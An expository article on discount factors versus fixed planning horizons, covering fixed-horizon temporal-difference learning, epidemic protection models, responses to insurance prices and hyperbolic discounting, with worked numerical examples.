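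Discounting remains more common partly because it is easier to compute with. In the average-reward version of the Bellman equation, errors are not guaranteed to shrink with each round of calculation. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) calls this the main technical obstacle and says average-reward theory is less developed as a result. A designer can approximate the average with a δ close to 1, but in a test that Dewanto and Gallagher report, a learning program with a high δ learned slowly, while one with a low δ learned a worse policy.

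### Learning with fixed horizons

A cutoff has an advantage when a program has to learn values from experience. The usual method is temporal-difference learning. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the program moves its estimate V(s) part of the way towards a target, r + δ·V(s′), which includes another of its own estimates. If the program uses one formula to estimate the values of many states, raising V(s) may also raise V(s′), and so raise the target. When it also learns from data that a different policy generated, the estimates can grow without limit.

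De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate estimate for each horizon so that no estimate learns from itself. The one-step estimate learns from the reward alone. The two-step estimate learns from the reward plus the one-step estimate of the next state, and so on up to the longest horizon, H. Each estimate becomes stable once the one for the next shorter horizon has. The method needs no discount factor, although a designer can add one.

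They tested it on a problem that Baird published in 1995 to show how the usual method fails. The problem has seven states and every reward is zero, so every correct value is zero, yet the usual method's estimates diverge. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps, with horizons up to 100, the new method's estimates were unstable at first but then consistently converged.

In a second test, a program had to leave a maze in which 75 percent of its moves were replaced by random ones. Even the best policy took about 62 steps on average. De Asis and colleagues compared cutoffs of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps with discount factors from 0.875 to 0.979 that had the same effective horizons. A cutoff of 8 did badly, but 16 did considerably better than the longer ones. The four discount factors performed about equally. De Asis and colleagues suggest that discounting always gives some weight to the distant, very noisy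 future, which a cutoff ignores. The long tail that makes discounting smooth can therefore be a disadvantage to a learner.

They also trained neural networks to land a simulated spacecraft. With H = 64, the fixed-horizon program improved more steadily than a standard one and was much less sensitive to the discount factor. The standard program diverged immediately with δ = 1. Neither program used a delayed copy of the network to supply the targets, which is a common way to stabilise training. Adding one helped the standard program slightly, but it still performed much worse than the fixed-horizon program.

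The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the program updates H estimates at every step. Richard Sutton, a coauthor of the paper, described the procedure in 1988 but did not test it because it required too much computation. If the policy is fixed, the program can skip most of the intermediate horizons, which cuts the work for H = 64 from 64 operations per step to 15. It cannot skip them while it is also improving its policy, because the best action may differ from one horizon to the next.

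Estimates for separate horizons show when rewards arrive. The three-step estimate minus the two-step estimate is the expected reward on the third step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses this method to explain a policy by its expected outcomes at each future step. For a fixed policy, the discounted value for every δ can also be calculated from the estimates. It is the average of the undiscounted estimates for all horizons, weighted by the probabilities of the random lease. When δ is 0.9, that is 0.1 times the one-step value, plus 0.09 times the two-step value, and so on.

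A later paper, *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021), proves that a related method is stable and converges, and applies it to electricity grids. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, analyse programs that learn the whole distribution of possible total rewards under a fixed policy. The amount of data needed grows with the cutoff H in the same way as it grows with 1/(1 − δ) in the discounted case. A cutoff of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9 therefore need about the same amount of data, and the benefit of the cutoff is stability.

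Other researchers mix horizons instead of choosing one. De Asis and colleagues suggested learning how much weight to give each horizon, and *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops such a method, in which the mixture can differ from state to state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses nearly exponential weights but caps the very long, rare horizons to make learning more stable.

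## Responses that need only a discount factor

A shopkeeper makes lanterns for a festival. Each day leaves time for one extra lantern, which takes effort c and brings a benefit of B on the day of the festival. A shopkeeper who has neither a cutoff nor a discount factor and expects B to exceed c would start as soon as they learned the date, however distant it was. One who starts later gives distant days less weight, and the starting day depends on how the weights decrease with distance.

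### Preparing for a known date

With a rolling cutoff of 10, the shopkeeper first counts the festival when it is nine days away, and so starts then whether a lantern is worth slightly more than its cost or a hundred times as much. A discounter starts once the discounted benefit δ^k·B exceeds the cost c, where k is the number of days left, and so starts earlier when the benefit is larger.

| Benefit of a lantern divided by its cost | Starting day, cutoff of 10 | Starting day, δ = 0.9 | Starting day, δ = 0.95 |
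|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 days before | 3 days before | 7 days before |
| 3 | 9 days before | 10 days before | 21 days before |
| 10 | 9 days before | 21 days before | 44 days before |
| 100 | 9 days before | 43 days before | 89 days before |

As in the machine example, the discounter switches abruptly from no to yes. If a lantern costs 1 and brings 3, and the daily discount factor is 0.9, the discounted payoff is 0.94 eleven days ahead and 1.05 ten days ahead, so work starts ten days before the payoff.

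The response is gradual only if the shopkeeper can adjust the amount of work. Suppose each lantern brings 10 at the festival and making e lanterns in a day costs e²/2, so each extra one is harder. A discounter does best by making 10·δ^k lanterns on the day k days before the festival. With δ = 0.9, this is 1.2 lanterns twenty days ahead, 3.5 ten days ahead and 9 the day before. A shopkeeper who doesn't discount but plans only ten days ahead makes none until the tenth day before the festival and 10 a day from then on.

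These results assume that the shopkeeper cannot make up for an unused day later. If one lantern were enough, a discounter would make it as late as possible, because waiting also means the cost is discounted more.

### Putting off a loss that will come anyway

In the lantern example, discounting delays a response that would otherwise start at once, but it can also create a response. Suppose a household owes a repair bill of 100 and can pay a fee of 5 to postpone it for a month. Without discounting, the fee is wasted, because the bill will still be 100. With δ = 0.9, a bill of 100 next month counts as 90 today, so the household gains 10 for a fee of 5. Paying the fee every month forever has a total discounted cost of 50, less than the bill.

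A more patient household, with δ = 0.99, pays the bill at once because a month's delay is worth 1, which is less than the fee. In general, postponing a loss of L by one period is worth (1 − δ)·L, so the incentive to postpone shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

A cutoff gives a different pattern. With a cutoff of 10 months, the household gains nothing by moving the bill from this month to next, since both months count in full. But moving it from nine months away to ten removes it from the plan, which is worth the full 100. If the cutoff rolls, the bill is nine months away again the next month, and the household will again pay up to 100 to postpone it by another month.

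### Protection during an epidemic

Illness can resemble the repair bill if people expect to catch a disease sooner or later. In *Planning horizon affects prophylactic decision-making and epidemic dynamics*, Nardin, Miller and colleagues (2016) modelled people deciding whether to protect themselves, for example with a mask. At each decision, a person adds up expected utility over the next N periods, without discounting, and chooses the option with the higher total.

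In the first example disease, a healthy person receives 1 per period without protection and 0.95 with it, while an ill person receives 0.1. Illness lasts about 65 periods and leaves lasting harm, so a recovered person receives 0.95. Protection reduces the chance of infection by 90 percent. If a tenth of the population is ill, the chance of infection per period is about 0.31 percent without protection and 0.031 percent with it. People assume that this share of ill people, the prevalence, will stay the same throughout the plan.

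The formulas in the paper give the following values at 10 percent prevalence.

| Cutoff, in periods | Cost of protection until infection | Value of the illness that protection prevents within the plan | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.12 | No protection |
| 100 | 4.3 | 6.7 | Protection |
| 10,000 | 16.3 | 2.7 | No protection |

With a short cutoff, the cost of protection starts immediately, but most of the possible illness falls outside the plan. With a very long cutoff, even a protected person will probably fall ill before the plan ends. Protection then mostly delays the illness, which has no value because every period in the plan counts fully, while the cost of protection accumulates. Nardin and colleagues describe the attitude at very long cutoffs as wanting to "get it over with". At 10 percent prevalence, people protect themselves only if the cutoff is between about 54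 and 4,100 periods.

Nardin and colleagues then simulated the whole epidemic for 100,000 people, 100 of them ill at the start. With cutoffs of 1 and 30 periods, nobody changed behaviour. With cutoffs of 45 and 90, people protected themselves once the disease was common enough, which lowered the peak and prolonged the epidemic. When people reconsidered their choice more often, the disease could return in several waves, because they dropped protection as soon as prevalence fell.

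The second disease lasts about eight periods and causes no lasting harm. A planning horizon of 30 periods had a small effect on that epidemic, and horizons of 45 and 90 had none. With a horizon of 90, people would not protect themselves at any prevalence, because a short, mild illness followed by full health is better than a long period of precautions.

The calculation assumes that people choose once for the whole plan. Nardin and colleagues justify this by saying that the best choice now will remain the best throughout if prevalence is constant. But with a cutoff, the best choice can change near the end, because protection in the last period lowers the payoff and any benefit comes too late to be counted. If people could plan to drop protection towards the end, a cutoff of only 26 periods would be enough to make them protect themselves now.

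### The same disease with a discount factor

Replacing the cutoff with a discount factor shows whether the pattern depends on the cutoff. Nardin and colleagues did not do this, but their numbers are enough for the calculation. Let f be the chance of infection per period, g the chance of recovery and u the utility of a healthy period, which depends on whether the person uses protection. A recovered person receives u_R in every period, so recovery is worth V_rec = u_R/(1 − δ). An ill person receives u_I now and next period either recovers or is still ill. Solving the Bellman equation for each state gives

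V_ill = (u_I + δ·g·V_rec)/(1 − δ(1 − g))

V = (u + δ·f·V_ill)/(1 − δ(1 − f))

V is the value of being healthy now. Here is V with and without protection, again for the first disease at 10 percent prevalence.

| δ | Value without protection | Value with protection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.79 | 9.48 | No protection |
| 0.99 | 90.9 | 94.0 | Protection |
| 0.9999 | 9,460.9 | 9,457.3 | No protection |

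Without a cutoff, people still protect themselves only at intermediate values of δ, now between about 0.970 and 0.99986. This range corresponds to effective horizons of about 33 to 6,900 periods, compared with 54 to 4,100 for the cutoff. Less patient people give the later illness too little weight, while for more patient people, delaying the illness is worth too little to justify the cost, as with the bill for the household with δ = 0.99.

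The assumption that one choice stays best is correct here, because a discounter who expects constant prevalence faces the same problem in every period until infection.

A second result of Nardin and colleagues does not hold under exponential discounting. They found that for some cutoffs, people protect themselves only when prevalence is neither too low nor too high. For example, with a cutoff of 2,000 periods, people protect themselves against the first disease at a prevalence of 40 percent but not at 50 percent, because at 50 percent they expect to catch it before the cutoff whether or not they protect themselves. Nardin and colleagues conclude that exaggerating a risk can discourage people from taking precautions.

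With a discount factor, protection is better whenever

f·[(u_P − v) − ρ(u_S − v)] > (u_S − u_P)·(1 − δ)/δ

Here f is the chance of infection without protection, ρ is the fraction of that chance that remains with protection, and u_S and u_P are the utilities of a healthy period without and with protection. The number v is (1 − δ)·V_ill, the value of falling ill expressed per period. Prevalence affects only f, so higher prevalence can make people start using protection but can never make them stop. With δ = 0.99, they use it against the first disease whenever prevalence exceeds about 5.4 percent. People who discount exponentially always gain something by delaying an illness, even if infection is nearly certain. The warning about exaggerated risk therefore depends on the finite planning horizon.

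For the mild second disease, no value of δ makes protection worthwhile until prevalence reaches about 16 percent. The epidemic without precautions peaks at about 15 percent, so discounters would never take precautions, whereas some people with a cutoff of 30 did.

### A model that relies on discounting alone

Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni (2023), in *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks*, chose a discount factor instead of a cutoff. They object that a cutoff drops future utility abruptly and adds a parameter, which makes the model harder to fit to data. With their δ of 0.9 per day, utility a week away has about 48 percent of the weight of utility today, and utility a month away has about 4 percent. They regard this δ as covering both ordinary impatience and the hope of a cure or vaccine.

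People in the model choose a level of social activity a between 0 and 1, where 1 is normal. Activity gives a utility of log a − a + 1, which is highest at a = 1, and each day of illness carries a fixed penalty. Nemati Fard and colleagues observe that discounting is ultimately what causes people to respond to the disease. Without discounting, reducing activity would postpone the infection but not reduce its penalty, just as postponing a repair bill would not reduce the bill.

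The formula they use for the best level of activity hides this. Let P be the daily chance of infection, which rises with activity, and α the expected cost of an infection. The expected discounted loss is

α·δ·P/(1 − δ(1 − P))

They simplify the denominator to 1 − δ on the grounds that P is small. But P has to be small compared with 1 − δ, not just compared with 1. The simplified formula therefore fails for patient people and wrongly implies that they are the most cautious.

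The next table shows the difference for a person who has a 2 percent daily chance of infection at normal activity and a 10 percent daily chance of recovery once ill. The daily penalty for illness is 1.9, about as bad as cutting social activity to 6 percent of normal.

| δ | Best activity, simplified formula | Best activity, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
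| 0.95 | 80% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 74% | 96% |
| 0.999 | 73% | 99.9% |

The full formula and the recalculated model of Nardin and colleagues both give the strongest response at intermediate values of δ. The simplification introduces little error into the simulations of Nemati Fard and colleagues while the disease is rare, because they use δ = 0.9 and test values from 0.8 to 0.95. The error is larger near the peak. If 10 percent of the population were ill and everyone were as active as usual, the daily chance of infection would be 3 percent, which is not small compared with 1 − δ = 10 percent.

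In the simulations, people's caution lowered the peak. It reduced the total number of infections much more if people knew which of their own contacts were ill than if they knew only the overall prevalence.

### Expecting the epidemic to stay the same

The claim that discounting causes the response also depends on people expecting present conditions to last forever. Infection is then inevitable, and precautions can only delay it. If people expect the epidemic to end, they may be able to avoid infection altogether, which is worth something even without discounting.

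*Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* models people who foresee the course of an epidemic, and it ignores economic discounting. Even if they expect no vaccine, they distance enough to lengthen the epidemic from about 10 disease generations to about 50. If they expect a vaccine on a known date, they distance more the sooner it is due. If it is due after 100 generations, they behave as if it were never coming. A discount factor is therefore sufficient for a response to future illness, but necessary only if the illness is unavoidable.

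Nemati Fard and colleagues defend the assumption of constant conditions by arguing that it is least realistic for distant days, to which discounting gives little weight. They add that ordinary people, who may not know how fast the disease spreads, could hardly forecast the epidemic. In a later version of the paper, which Nemati Fard and Starnini (2025) published with Alberto Bisin and Michele Tizzoni, people follow a rule of thumb because they believe their forecasts are imprecise.

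The assumption matters more in models with long cutoffs, where distant days count almost in full. Espinoza, Marathe and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptomatic individuals can increase the final epidemic size under adaptive human behavior*, let people choose their daily number of contacts using both a cutoff and a discount factor. The discount factor δ is 0.99986 per day, a discount rate of about 5 percent a year, so a day 25 days away still has 99.6 percent of today's weight. The cutoff accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the weight people give the future.

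Espinoza and colleagues found that the fewest people caught the disease when everyone planned 20 to 25 days ahead. This held for every share of symptomless infections they tried, however infectious those cases were. With shorter horizons, people gave too little weight to the time they would spend ill. With longer ones, they gave a lot of weight to life after recovery, which made infection look less serious. The researchers suggest that expecting prevalence to stay constant may also distort people's assessment of risk over long horizons.

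A cutoff of 20 to 25 days is best for the population as a whole, but not necessarily for the person planning, who ignores the risk of infecting others. The best cutoff also varied with how contagious the disease was and how much utility people lost while ill, so 20 to 25 days is not a general recommendation. In a follow-up model, Espinoza, Swarup and colleagues (2022) divided the population into people who take precautions and people who do not, and the best cutoff also depended on the mix of the two groups (*Heterogeneous adaptive behavioral responses may increase epidemic burden*).

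In a third version, people are connected in a network and each notices only infected neighbours. *Localized risk perception triggers early behavioral adaptations in epidemics on networks* (Espinoza, Calvo-Monge and colleagues, 2025) uses a cutoff of seven days in its main simulations. Lengthening the cutoff made people try less hard to avoid contacts.

*When Self-Protection Backfires* (2026), which models addiction that spreads through social contact, also assumes that people expect the present situation to persist. It notes that people who foresaw a rising epidemic would reduce their contacts earlier.

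### When the end date is uncertain

In *Partial health status observability and time horizon uncertainty*, Doebeli and Vladimirsky (2026) modelled people who know that an effective vaccine will arrive and end the epidemic on day 150 or day 300, and know the probability of each. Everyone takes the course of the epidemic as given and chooses a contact rate without discounting the future.

As day 150 approaches, when a vaccine may arrive, healthy people without immunity become more careful. Early infection has what Doebeli and Vladimirsky call a "silver lining", because someone who recovers can socialise freely while immunity lasts, about 90 days on average. This benefit shrinks as day 150 nears, since nobody needs to be careful after the vaccine arrives. If day 150 passes without a vaccine, the benefit returns and contact rates jump. The jump is larger if people had thought a vaccine on day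 150 more likely.

Doebeli and Vladimirsky point out that people have relaxed their precautions on learning that an epidemic would last much longer than they had expected. Commentators usually attribute this to fatigue, but the incentive in the model could partly explain it.

A constant daily chance of a vaccine arriving would remove both the run-up and the jump. As with the open-ended lease, the expected wait would stay the same from day to day, so people would change their behaviour only when the epidemic changed.

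These models describe what people would do if they maximised a stated sum, and there is some evidence that people do not. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, players chose whether to protect themselves from a virtual disease. Their choices were strongly related to whether they had been infected before, which should not matter to a fully informed player who looks only ahead. Standard models predict that such players would protect themselves whenever prevalence exceeded some threshold.

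### Responses to future prices

Insurance contracts provide evidence from everyday decisions because they can raise the price of care later in the year on terms that patients can know in advance. Medicare Part D, the US drug insurance programme for older people, had a coverage gap known as the "donut hole", where the insurance became much less generous once a patient's drug spending for the year reached a certain level.

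Suppose a pill costs 10, and a patient pays 2.50 of that before the coverage gap and the full 10 inside it. If the patient is certain to reach the gap in 20 weeks, an extra pill today costs 2.50 and uses up some of the remaining cover, so one later pill will cost 10 instead of 2.50. The true price of the extra pill today is therefore 2.50 + 7.50·δ^20, where δ is the weekly discount factor.

| How the patient weighs the future | Price of an extra pill today |
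|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2.50 |
| Cutoff of 10 weeks | 2.50 |
| δ = 0.9 per week | 3.41 |
| δ = 0.995 per week | 9.28 |
| Counts every week in full | 10.00 |

A patient who looks ahead should cut back long before reaching the coverage gap, where the price of drugs rises. Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf (2015), in *The Response of Drug Expenditure to Nonlinear Contract Design*, studied this with records of insurance contracts and prescription purchases. Many patients' annual spending ended close to the start of the gap. This does not show that they looked ahead, because someone who ignores the future also buys less when the price rises.

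A better test compares people who face the same price now but different prices later. A 2013 working paper did this using people's birth months. Someone who joins the programme on turning 65 in February has eleven months to reach the gap during the first year, while someone who joins in October has three. The two can pay the same price for their first prescription but have different chances of paying a higher price before the year ends. Their drug use differed in response to the future price, so at least some patients looked ahead.

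To predict the effects of other contracts, Einav and colleagues estimated a model of how patients decide during the year. Preliminary estimates in the working paper suggested that closing the gap would raise spending by $180 a year per person, or about 10 percent. Part of the increase would come from people who had not been reaching the gap but would buy more once they no longer risked reaching it.

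Such predictions depend on the model of behaviour. *Bunching at the Kink* (2016), a later paper by the same authors, shows that different economic models can reproduce the same bunching at the start of the gap. We therefore cannot infer how much patients care about later prices from the bunching alone, just as we cannot infer δ from a machine owner's choices alone.

The response to birth month is stronger evidence that patients look ahead, but it does not show whether they use a cutoff or a discount factor. The lantern example suggests comparing patients who expect a small price rise with those who expect a large one. Both groups would start economising the same number of weeks in advance if they shared a cutoff, whereas those expecting the larger rise would start earlier if they shared a discount factor and economising took some effort or inconvenience.

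## How hyperbolic discounting differs from both

In an example from Frederick and colleagues, someone may prefer 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30. An exponential discounter cannot make both choices, because with a fixed δ each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Psychologists and economists often describe people who do make both using the hyperbolic rule, w(k) = 1/(1 + κk), where κ > 0 sets how quickly the weight falls. With κ = 0.2, a reward five periods away gets half the weight of one today, and a reward twenty periods away gets a fifth.

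### Impatience at each delay

Impatience at delay k is the share of its weight that a reward loses when it moves one period further away, 1 − w(k+1)/w(k). For an exponential discounter, it is 1 − δ at every delay. For a hyperbolic discounter, it is κ/(1 + κ(k + 1)), which shrinks towards zero as k grows. With a cutoff, it is zero until the reward reaches the last period that counts, where it is one because another period of delay removes all its weight.

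| Delay (k) | Impatience with δ = 0.9 | Impatience with κ = 0.2 | Impatience with a cutoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 7.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 3.8% | No weight left to lose |

The cutoff therefore departs from the exponential rule in the opposite direction to the hyperbola. On a graph of the logarithm of the weight against delay, exponential weights give a straight line, hyperbolic weights give a curve that starts steeply and flattens out, and a cutoff gives a flat line that drops vertically at the horizon. Prelec (2004) argues in *Decreasing Impatience* that this flattening of the curve defines hyperbolic discounting, whatever the exact formula.

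The hyperbolic formula cannot approximate a cutoff, because impatience falls with delay for every positive κ. In *Non-hyperbolic time inconsistency*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2009) see this as a practical problem for researchers who fit the formula to individuals, because some people become more impatient as the delay grows.

### Two reversals in opposite directions

A person choosing between 100 at delay d and 110 one day later takes the 100 if the extra day reduces the reward's value by more than one eleventh, that is, if impatience at delay d is above 9.1 percent. The table gives the present value of the 100 first and of the 110 second.

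| Delay of the 100 (d) | δ = 0.9 | κ = 0.2 | Rolling cutoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **100** or 99 | **100** or 91.7 | 100 or **110** |
| 4 | **65.6** or 65.0 | **55.6** or 55.0 | 100 or **110** |
| 6 | **53.1** or 52.6 | 45.5 or **45.8** | 100 or **110** |
| 8 | **43.0** or 42.6 | 38.5 or **39.3** | 100 or **110** |
| 9 | **38.7** or 38.4 | 35.7 or **36.7** | **100** or 0 |

The exponential discounter always chooses the 100. The hyperbolic discounter chooses the 110 when the 100 is six or more days away, is indifferent at five days, and chooses the 100 at four or fewer. The planner with the rolling cutoff chooses the 100 when it is nine days away, because the 110 is still beyond the cutoff, and switches to the 110 a day later.

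The hyperbolic discounter and the planner with the cutoff can both lose money by changing their minds. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter is due to receive 100 in six days. They would pay 0.2 today to exchange it for 110 in seven days. Six days later they would pay 5 to change back, because they value 110 a day away at only 91.7 and would rather have 95 now. They end up with the original 100, less 5.2 in fees. The planner with the cutoff, if due to receive 110 in ten days, can pay 5 to exchange it for 100 in nine days, then pay another 5 the next day to undo the exchange. Prelec measures how far a person is from the exponential rule in a similar way. The faster their impatience falls, the more often they end up with an option worse than another they could have had.

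The two rules also lead to opposite mistakes in the earlier stopping problem, where the reward at step t is t/(t + 1). The agent with a rolling cutoff keeps postponing and never collects. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.045 plans at step 1 to stop at step 5, but at step 4 it prefers 0.8 immediately to 0.833 a step later, so it stops one step early.

### A family of rules with a cutoff at one end

Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, propose a formula that covers both directions:

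w(k) = exp(−(ak)^b)

If b = 1, this is exponential discounting with δ = e^(−a). If b is below 1, impatience falls with delay, as it does under the hyperbolic rule, though the formulas differ. If b is above 1, impatience rises with delay. The parameter a sets the time scale, and the weights below use a = 0.1.

| Periods from now (k) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
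| 5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

All the curves meet at a delay of 1/a, here ten periods, where the weight is e^(−1), or about 0.37. Ebert and Prelec treat this point as the border between the near and the far future. Lowering b reduces the weight of periods before the border and raises the weight of periods after it. As b grows, the curve approaches a cutoff at 1/a, which they call an "extended present". As b shrinks towards zero, the weight of every future period approaches 0.37, so the person distinguishes only between now and later.

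Ebert and Prelec interpret b as sensitivity to time. Making a delay 1 percent longer raises −log w by b percent, so a person with a low b responds too little to differences in delay. An exponential discounter's choice between two dated rewards stays the same if both dates move back by the same amount. Ebert and Prelec derive the formula by replacing this condition with a weaker one, that comparisons between intervals do not depend on the unit of time. For example, if the wait from today to tomorrow matters as much to someone as the wait from day 6 to day 10, then the wait from now to next week must matter as much as the wait from week 6 to week 10. This person's b is about 0.59, the value at which 10^b − 6^b = 1.

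### What each rule implies about the ending

The rules also correspond to different beliefs about when a process will end. A cutoff fits a known end date, and exponential weights fit a known, constant chance of ending in each period. Hyperbolic weights fit a chance of ending that is constant but unknown.

Suppose a customer leases a machine from a company that recalls either 5 percent or 50 percent of its machines each period, and the customer considers the two rates equally likely. The chance that the lease reaches the next period is the average of 0.95 and 0.5, or 0.725, so impatience at delay 0 is 27.5 percent. The chance that the lease lasts ten periods is about 0.300, and the chance that it lasts eleven is about 0.285, so impatience at delay 10 is only about 5 percent. Impatience falls because a lease that lasts ten periods almost certainly comes from a company with the lower recall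 rate.

Two possible values give weights that are only roughly hyperbolic. An exact hyperbola comes from a particular spread of beliefs, as Peter Sozou showed in 1998. Let λ be the rate of ending per period, so that the chance of lasting k periods is e^(−λk). Suppose the person's belief about λ follows a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(s−1)·e^(−cλ), where s and c are positive numbers. The average chance of lasting k periods is then

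(c/(c + k))^s = 1/(1 + k/c)^s

When s = 1, this is the hyperbolic rule with κ = 1/c. If κ = 0.2, the person expects a rate of 0.2 per period on average but thinks lower rates are more likely than higher ones.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, studies a person who discounts both because later utility matters less to them and because it may never arrive. If the discounting for the first reason is exponential, impatience falls with delay exactly when the chance of ending, given survival so far, falls over time. In Halevy's example, a person may doubt that a promised payment will arrive in a week, but if a promise has held good for a year, they have less reason to doubt that it will hold for another week.

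Death is a harder case because an adult's risk of dying rises with age, which should make impatience rise too. Halevy answers that people do not know how frail they are. Each year a person survives is evidence of a strong constitution, and this can lower their estimate of the risk by more than ageing raises it.

### Updating the belief or restarting the hyperbola

Someone who derives hyperbolic weights from an unknown chance of ending should revise the belief as time passes. After j periods without an ending, the gamma distribution has the same s, but c + j in place of c. With s = 1, the person still has hyperbolic weights, but with a smaller κ:

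κ after j periods = κ/(1 + κj)

If κ starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.1 after five periods and 0.05 after fifteen. Suppose the person initially plans to wait for the 110, due in seven days, instead of taking the 100, due in six. By the sixth day, κ has fallen to about 0.09, so the 110 due the next day is worth 110/1.09, or about 100.8, and the person still waits. Someone whose κ stays at 0.2 values the 110 at 91.7 and takes the 100.

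A person who updates as the process continues is time consistent, because updating keeps the remaining weights in proportion, as with other uncertain endings. Restarting the hyperbola every morning means ignoring the fact that the process has lasted so far. Halevy proves more generally that someone who updates correctly keeps to their plans whatever the pattern of risk, provided that their pure preference for earlier utility is exponential.

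Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, conclude that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for two different things. One is a difference between separate problems, where a person is more patient when choosing between two distant rewards than between two near ones. Sozou's account explains this. The other is a change of mind within a single problem as time passes. For example, a person might decide in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, and then put it off when April comes. Sozou's account predicts the opposite, because a person who still has the task at the end of March should think it less likely to disappear by 15 April, and so be more determined to do it on the 1st.

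### Changing one's mind for good reason

Dasgupta and Maskin attribute such changes of mind to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and a flock of crows may eat the fruit at any time.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 5, while the blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen on day 10. Each crop has a 5 percent chance of ripening on any earlier day, and the crows have a 10 percent chance of coming each day. At the start, the blackberries are worth about 6.5 to the bird and the raspberries about 6.3, so it watches the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened by day 4, the blackberries are worth about 8.3 and the raspberries 9.0, so the bird switches. An early blackberry harvest is now much less likely, while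 the raspberries should be ripe the next day.

The bird discounts exponentially, at δ = 0.9, and benefits from switching. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution could have turned this sensible response into an urge that misleads animals and people when a reward has a fixed date. A change of mind is therefore not enough to show that someone discounts hyperbolically.

Adamou, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Microfoundations of Discounting*, object that accounts based on risk need a specific kind of uncertainty to produce a hyperbola, and do not apply when a payment is practically certain. They suppose instead that people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. If wealth grows by separate payments, and receiving one frees the person to pursue the next, the person should choose the higher payment per day. Given a choice between 100 in d days and 110 a day later, the person compares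 100/d with 110/(d + 1), and the 110 is better only if d is above 10. In general, a payment that arrives D days after an earlier one due in H days must be 1 + D/H times as large to match it. The discount factor is therefore 1/(1 + D/H), a hyperbola with κ = 1/H. The person always prefers faster growth, but the payment that provides it can change as the dates come closer.

This theory gives κ no freedom, since the time to the earlier payment determines it, so an experiment could refute it.

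*Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, likewise treats hyperbolic discounting as a possible rational response to how rewards grow and how likely they are to disappear. It shows that slower growth in rewards produces the same choices as faster discounting, so observing choices alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### The infinite total and quasi-hyperbolic weights

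Hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. With κ = 0.2, they add up to about 5.8 over the first 10 periods, 15.7 over the first 100 and 27.0 over the first 1,000, and each further tenfold increase adds about 11.5. Endless plans can therefore still have infinite value, which discounting was meant to prevent. In the cake problem with logarithmic utility, the best slice is one divided by the total weight, so the formula gives a hyperbolic discounter a slice of zero.

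*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) shows that if rewards are bounded, the total is finite when s in the gamma distribution is above 1. With s = 2 and c = 5, for instance, the weights add up to about 5.5. When s is 1 or less, the person puts so much probability on very low chances of ending that the expected length of the process is infinite.

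Even when the total is finite, the best choice can depend on the date as well as the state, because the weights fall by a smaller proportion each period as time passes. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, criticise the method in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* for using one policy at every date. Their program keeps the discount weights set at the start and learns a policy that varies with the date, which makes it time consistent, and it did better on Atari games. For problems without an end, they suggest following the general weights up to a planning horizon and then switching to an exponential discounter's policy, and they bound the loss from doing so. The later policy's value serves as the terminal value, as in the models of planners with a cutoff.

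Economists more often avoid the infinite total with quasi-hyperbolic weights: 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, .... β, usually below 1, reduces the weight of everything after the present, and δ discounts each period as usual. Frederick and colleagues trace the formula to Phelps and Pollak, who used it in 1968 to study how generations treat each other, and credit Jon Elster with applying it to individuals in 1979. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, the weight falls 24 percent from now to the next period and 5 percent in each period after that. The weights sum to 1 + 0.76/0.05, or 16.2.

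This person plans to wait for the 110 whenever the 100 is at least a day away, but takes the 100 on the day itself. Peitler shows that such a person changes their mind only when a decision affects the present period. A hyperbolic discounter can change their mind while both rewards are still several days away, as happened in the earlier table between six days and four.

In the cake problem, a hyperbolic discounter eats more tomorrow than planned, while a person with a rolling cutoff eats less. With β = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and logarithmic utility, the total weight is 8.2, so the hyperbolic discounter eats 12.2 percent of the cake today and plans to eat 10 percent of the remainder tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, they eat 12.2 percent of the remainder instead. A person with a rolling cutoff of 10 plans to eat a ninth of the remainder tomorrow but eats only a tenth.

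### Planners who foresee their change of mind

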